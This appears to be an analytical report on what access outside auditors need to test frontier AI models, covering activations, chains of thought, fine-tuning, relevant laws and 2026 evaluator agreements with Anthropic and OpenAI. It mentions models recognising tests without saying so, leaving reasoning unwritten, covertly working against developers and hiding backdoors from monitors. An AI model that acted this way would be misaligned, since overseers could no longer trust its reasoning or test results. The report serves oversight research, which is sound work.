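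*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) objects that retraining produces a new model instead of examining the one under audit. It instead recovers "forgotten" facts by emphasising key words in the prompt, without changing the weights. For questions about ability, the objection isn't decisive, because a few examples can't have supplied a complex skill. The objection is stronger when the question is what happened on a particular occasion. Success after training, like success with a new prompt, doesn't show whether the model was guessing when it first answered "No".

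## What access each test needs and who grants it

Anyone can ask a model for the factors of 391, but only someone who holds its weights can let an auditor read its activations or fine-tune it. For the leading commercial models, that is the developer, who therefore largely decides which questions an auditor can answer.

The table gives the least access that can produce useful evidence on each question. Few of these tests settle their question alone.

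| Question | Least access |
|---|---|
| Can the model give the factors of 391 when asked? | Outputs |
| Does it state facts it normally withholds when the auditor writes the start of its reply? | Control of the reply format |
| Does it rank right answers above wrong ones, even though it answers "YES" to everything? | Logits |
| Did it write "17 × 23" and then leave this out of its answer? | Raw chain of thought |
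| Did it represent 17 without writing it? | Activations |
| Did that representation affect the answer? | Steering, or another way to change activations during a run |
| Can it factor other numbers after training on one or two examples? | Fine-tuning |
| Does a refusal hide an ability? | A version with reduced safeguards |
| Did training reward the model for leaving things out? | Training data and records |

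A version with reduced safeguards is one with little or no training to refuse requests. It is useful because a refusal looks the same whether or not the model could have done the task.

Having one kind of access doesn't always mean having the others. Someone with the weights of an open model can run every test in the table down to fine-tuning, and can often train away the model's refusals. But they can't learn from the weights what the developer rewarded in training or which filters it runs around the hosted version. Permission to read a chain of thought may not include permission to edit it, and Apollo Research and OpenAI needed to edit it for their experiment on o3's reasoning about whether it was being tested.

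### The case for going beyond outputs

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. At the time, outside auditors of the leading systems mostly had only black-box access. One of the paper's objections to black-box access is that an auditor who sees only outputs can't examine the parts of a system separately, and so can't tell a filter's effects from the model's. Another is that a developer who knows the test can adjust the model's answers to it without fixing the reasoning behind them.

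White-box access also makes it easier to search for bad behaviour. A gradient shows how small changes to an input would affect the score of a chosen output, so an auditor can use it to look for a triggering prompt instead of trying questions at random. This could expose some of the rare triggers that random questions miss, though not a backdoor that only a valid digital signature can open. With language models the guidance is rough, because text can only change by whole tokens. An auditor without the weights can get some of the same benefit by reusing attacks developed on open models. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from this approach.

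Testing for flattery illustrates what access to activations could add. If no classifier could tell from a model's activations whether a user had claimed to be liberal or conservative, that would be good evidence that the model doesn't tailor its answers to the user's politics, and stronger evidence than even-handed answers to a set of test questions. In practice, a capable model almost certainly represents the politics a user has stated, but that wouldn't show that it uses the information.

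Casper and colleagues also argue for *outside-the-box access* to code, training data, documentation and the results of the developer's own tests. This can save auditors time, because finding the right settings for fine-tuning a model can take weeks or months and the developer has already done it. In an audit of reasoning, the records can also show whether the developer trained the model against a probe or a chain-of-thought monitor, which the auditor is unlikely to learn from the finished model.

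In May 2026, Apollo Research and AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, proposed the minimum access outside evaluators should have when testing whether a model might escape human control: the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, versions with reduced safeguards, all relevant tools, and activations. Their main reason is that models increasingly recognise tests and may not write down that they have. If a developer steers its model to make it less aware of being tested, the two groups want outside evaluators to have an equivalent method.

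The proposal also calls for *parity*. Outside evaluators should get access that works as well as whatever the developer's own evaluators used, unless the developer can show that this is unnecessary or that an alternative would do. Under this rule, nobody has to keep a list of approved tools up to date, and the developer has already built whatever it must share. But a developer that never looks at activations would owe outsiders no access to them, so parity works best alongside a fixed minimum, which the proposal also includes.

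Apollo Research and AVERI argue that training can change a model's outputs more easily than it can suppress signals in its activations. That may be true of ordinary safety training, but Dingeto's experiment showed that a developer can train such a signal away on purpose.

### The case for starting with outputs

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues that every auditor should have at least black-box access, because it tests the specific system that people will use. Training data, training procedures and weights are less direct evidence. The same data or procedure can produce many different models, depending on the settings and the random starting weights, so an auditor who finds a worrying pattern in the data still doesn't know whether the model learned it. An auditor also can't tell from the weights alone what the hosted service filters out.

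Black-box tests are also cheaper and reveal fewer trade secrets. The same questions work on any model that takes the same kind of input, so auditors can standardise them and repeat them after every update. Internal tools usually have to be adapted to each model.

Black-box results show how a system would behave in practice only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Cen and Alur therefore go too far when they write that these results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to that behavior.

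Cen and Alur's position is otherwise compatible with that of Casper and colleagues. They defend black-box access as a minimum and accept that auditors often need more, because outputs can't show what developers intended or whether they followed good practice. Their example is Facebook's News Feed algorithm, which around 2017 gave emotional reactions five times the weight of a "like". This amplified emotional content, an effect Facebook hadn't intended and didn't detect until 2019. They think an earlier audit of the training procedure might have made the company reconsider.

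One way to decide how much further access an audit needs is to treat the audit as a hypothesis test. Like a legal presumption, the starting hypothesis stands unless whoever wants to overturn it supplies the evidence. The choice of hypothesis affects how willing a developer is to grant access. If a regulator presumes that a model lacks a dangerous ability until someone shows otherwise, the developer has little to gain from letting auditors look harder. The developer has a reason to allow a closer look if the regulator presumes that the ability is there, because it then needs good evidence to the contrary.

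### Security and immature methods

A leak could give a developer's methods to competitors or let criminals misuse its model, and attackers do target evaluators. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models, reported two incidents that year. In March, attackers stole a key to public models and used it to run up a large bill. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to get internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and then spent more on security.

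Another objection is that auditors don't yet know how to use deeper access well. In AuditBench, the best black-box tools did better than every white-box tool. Cotra (2026) worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but their training may simply have taught the models to do well on those benchmarks.

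This is a good reason to distrust a clean result from an internal test, but not to refuse access, since researchers can't find out whether their tools work on the leading models without trying them there. Evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too, as Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, points out in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

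### Access without a copy of the weights

An auditor can in principle run every test in the table without copying the weights. Casper and colleagues call it *de facto white-box access* when auditors can run any procedure on a model but can't copy its weights. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 fine-tuning service was an early, partial example. Customers submitted training examples and could query the fine-tuned model, while the weights stayed on OpenAI's servers.

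In another arrangement, auditors develop their tests on a mock version of the model and data, and the developer runs the finished tests on the real model. To look for unwritten factoring, an auditor could build a probe on the mock model, submit the code for training and testing the probe, and get back only a score for each of 1,000 numbers. The auditor would have to either trust that the developer ran the code on the right model or use one of the methods for checking that a record is genuine.

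Restricted interfaces need careful design, because activations can reveal weights. Much of a layer's computation is multiplying a list of numbers *x* by a table of weights *W*. If an auditor can see both *x* and the product *Wx*, every token provides one equation for each row of *W*. With 4,096 numbers in *x*, 4,096 sufficiently different tokens are enough to solve for the whole table. An interface that returns activations from only one point in the model, or only a probe's scores, makes the weights much harder to recover. Casper and colleagues think that sharing a small subset of the weights is unlikely to pose much risk. They suggest letting a developer object to a particular request, with someone else making the decision.

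Auditors can also work at the developer's offices, on machines the developer controls. This gives them more flexibility than an interface does and can keep sensitive data off their systems. Inspectors in other fields already work on site. For example, the International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 experts from about 80 countries into nuclear facilities.

Contracts and law can add protection. In the United States, financial auditors sign confidentiality terms, follow common standards and have to avoid conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer's employees may be more likely than auditors to pass on know-how, because AI companies regularly recruit from one another.

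### Duties to evaluate and rights of access

A law can require a company to evaluate its system without giving any outsider the right to look inside it. New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires an independent bias audit no more than a year before a tool is used. But as Cen and Alur explain, the city's rules don't specify how the auditor gets access to the algorithm.

The EU's AI Act requires companies to evaluate general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk. A Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, gives the details. According to Apollo Research, adequate access for in-house evaluators under the Code's Appendix 3.4 includes the chain of thought and, where appropriate, activations, gradients and logits. Appendix 3.5 commits signatories to using qualified independent evaluators as well. It allows exceptions, for instance if a model is similar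 to one already judged safe or the company has searched and can't find a suitable evaluator. Apollo Research wants official guidelines on what counts as state-of-the-art access for independent evaluators.

The AI Act gives its clearest right of access to the regulator, the European Commission. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. A university laboratory that wants to read a model's activations has no such right.

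California's SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and they must report how far outside evaluators were involved. They don't have to give any evaluator access. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows SB 53 and also gives outside evaluators no right of access.

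Other laws protect companies and users from auditors. Under California's privacy law, the rules on risk assessment don't require a business to divulge trade secrets. The EU's data protection law requires measures such as audits to be necessary and proportionate, which could limit an auditor who wants to read the chains of thought from real users' conversations.

Deep access to closed models therefore depends mostly on voluntary agreements. In 2026, companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

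### Anthropic and METR

Developers had been voluntarily granting more access for some time. OpenAI says in *strengthening safety with external testing* that it has supported outside tests of unreleased versions since GPT-4. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

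On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it was giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic says it aims to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. It is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture.

Six METR employees have Anthropic equipment and workspace. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, reports that they can use Anthropic's internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk-assessment team. The report doesn't list access to activations or fine-tuning. But Anthropic's own safety assessments have used both activations and steering, so the METR employees may well be able to use them too.

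*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's publications but can require certain redactions. METR's first major report examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, a question for which an evaluator needs company data more than activations. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes more than eleven weeks of work by the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, who held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

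METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster. When the chair of a UK parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined to provide the missing material and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

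Readers of the report can't check much of METR's reasoning, but they know that something is missing because METR had negotiated the right to disclose that material was redacted. An evaluator without that right could publish the same conclusions and leave readers unaware that the evidence behind them was secret.

METR has still disagreed with Anthropic in public under this arrangement. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR read a private version of Anthropic's August risk report. It agreed that the models covered in the report posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

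### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire (a company that studies the internals of AI models) and Transluce (a nonprofit research lab). The table draws on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and on the descriptions of the other three that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

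| Assessor | What it examines | Access described |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected released and unreleased models, training checkpoints, relevant training data and records, monitoring systems, some researchers |
| Goodfire | Training runs, to monitor and debug them | Model internals |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Outputs sampled from checkpoints, transcripts from training and tests, monitoring records |
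| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | A few models with their raw chains of thought, selected tests, past transcripts, safety documents |

Of the four descriptions, only Goodfire's mentions analysing internals. Goodfire will publish some of its findings, but their main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement looks a lot like contract work. None of the descriptions mentions fine-tuning, although METR can run "elicitation experiments", which might include it.

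Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI. Their questions include one about suppressed reasoning, namely whether reasoning relevant to undermining oversight would be detectable. Chains of thought alone can't settle this, because models can leave some reasoning unwritten. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that OpenAI narrowed the pilot. Researchers at Nightingale, another AI safety group, think the limits could prevent a definite finding.

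Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks, starting in early December. OpenAI approves the staff, supplies their devices and pays for computing, but doesn't pay Transluce. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot and will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

OpenAI can ask both Apollo Research and Transluce to redact confidential information. Apollo's terms rule out redactions made only because a finding is unfavourable, and both organisations can tell readers how redactions affected their conclusions. Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about such models. Newer models have tended to be harder to monitor, so this restriction may cover some of the most important results. The complete findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

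In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce says its pilot doesn't amount to this. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of Nightingale, objecting that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo Research's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee it hasn't pre-approved. OpenAI responded that there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

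In such a conversation, an engineer might recall that graders accidentally saw a model's chain of thought during training, which would make clean reasoning text much weaker evidence. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it independently. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could disclose that and explain how the refusal limited the conclusions.
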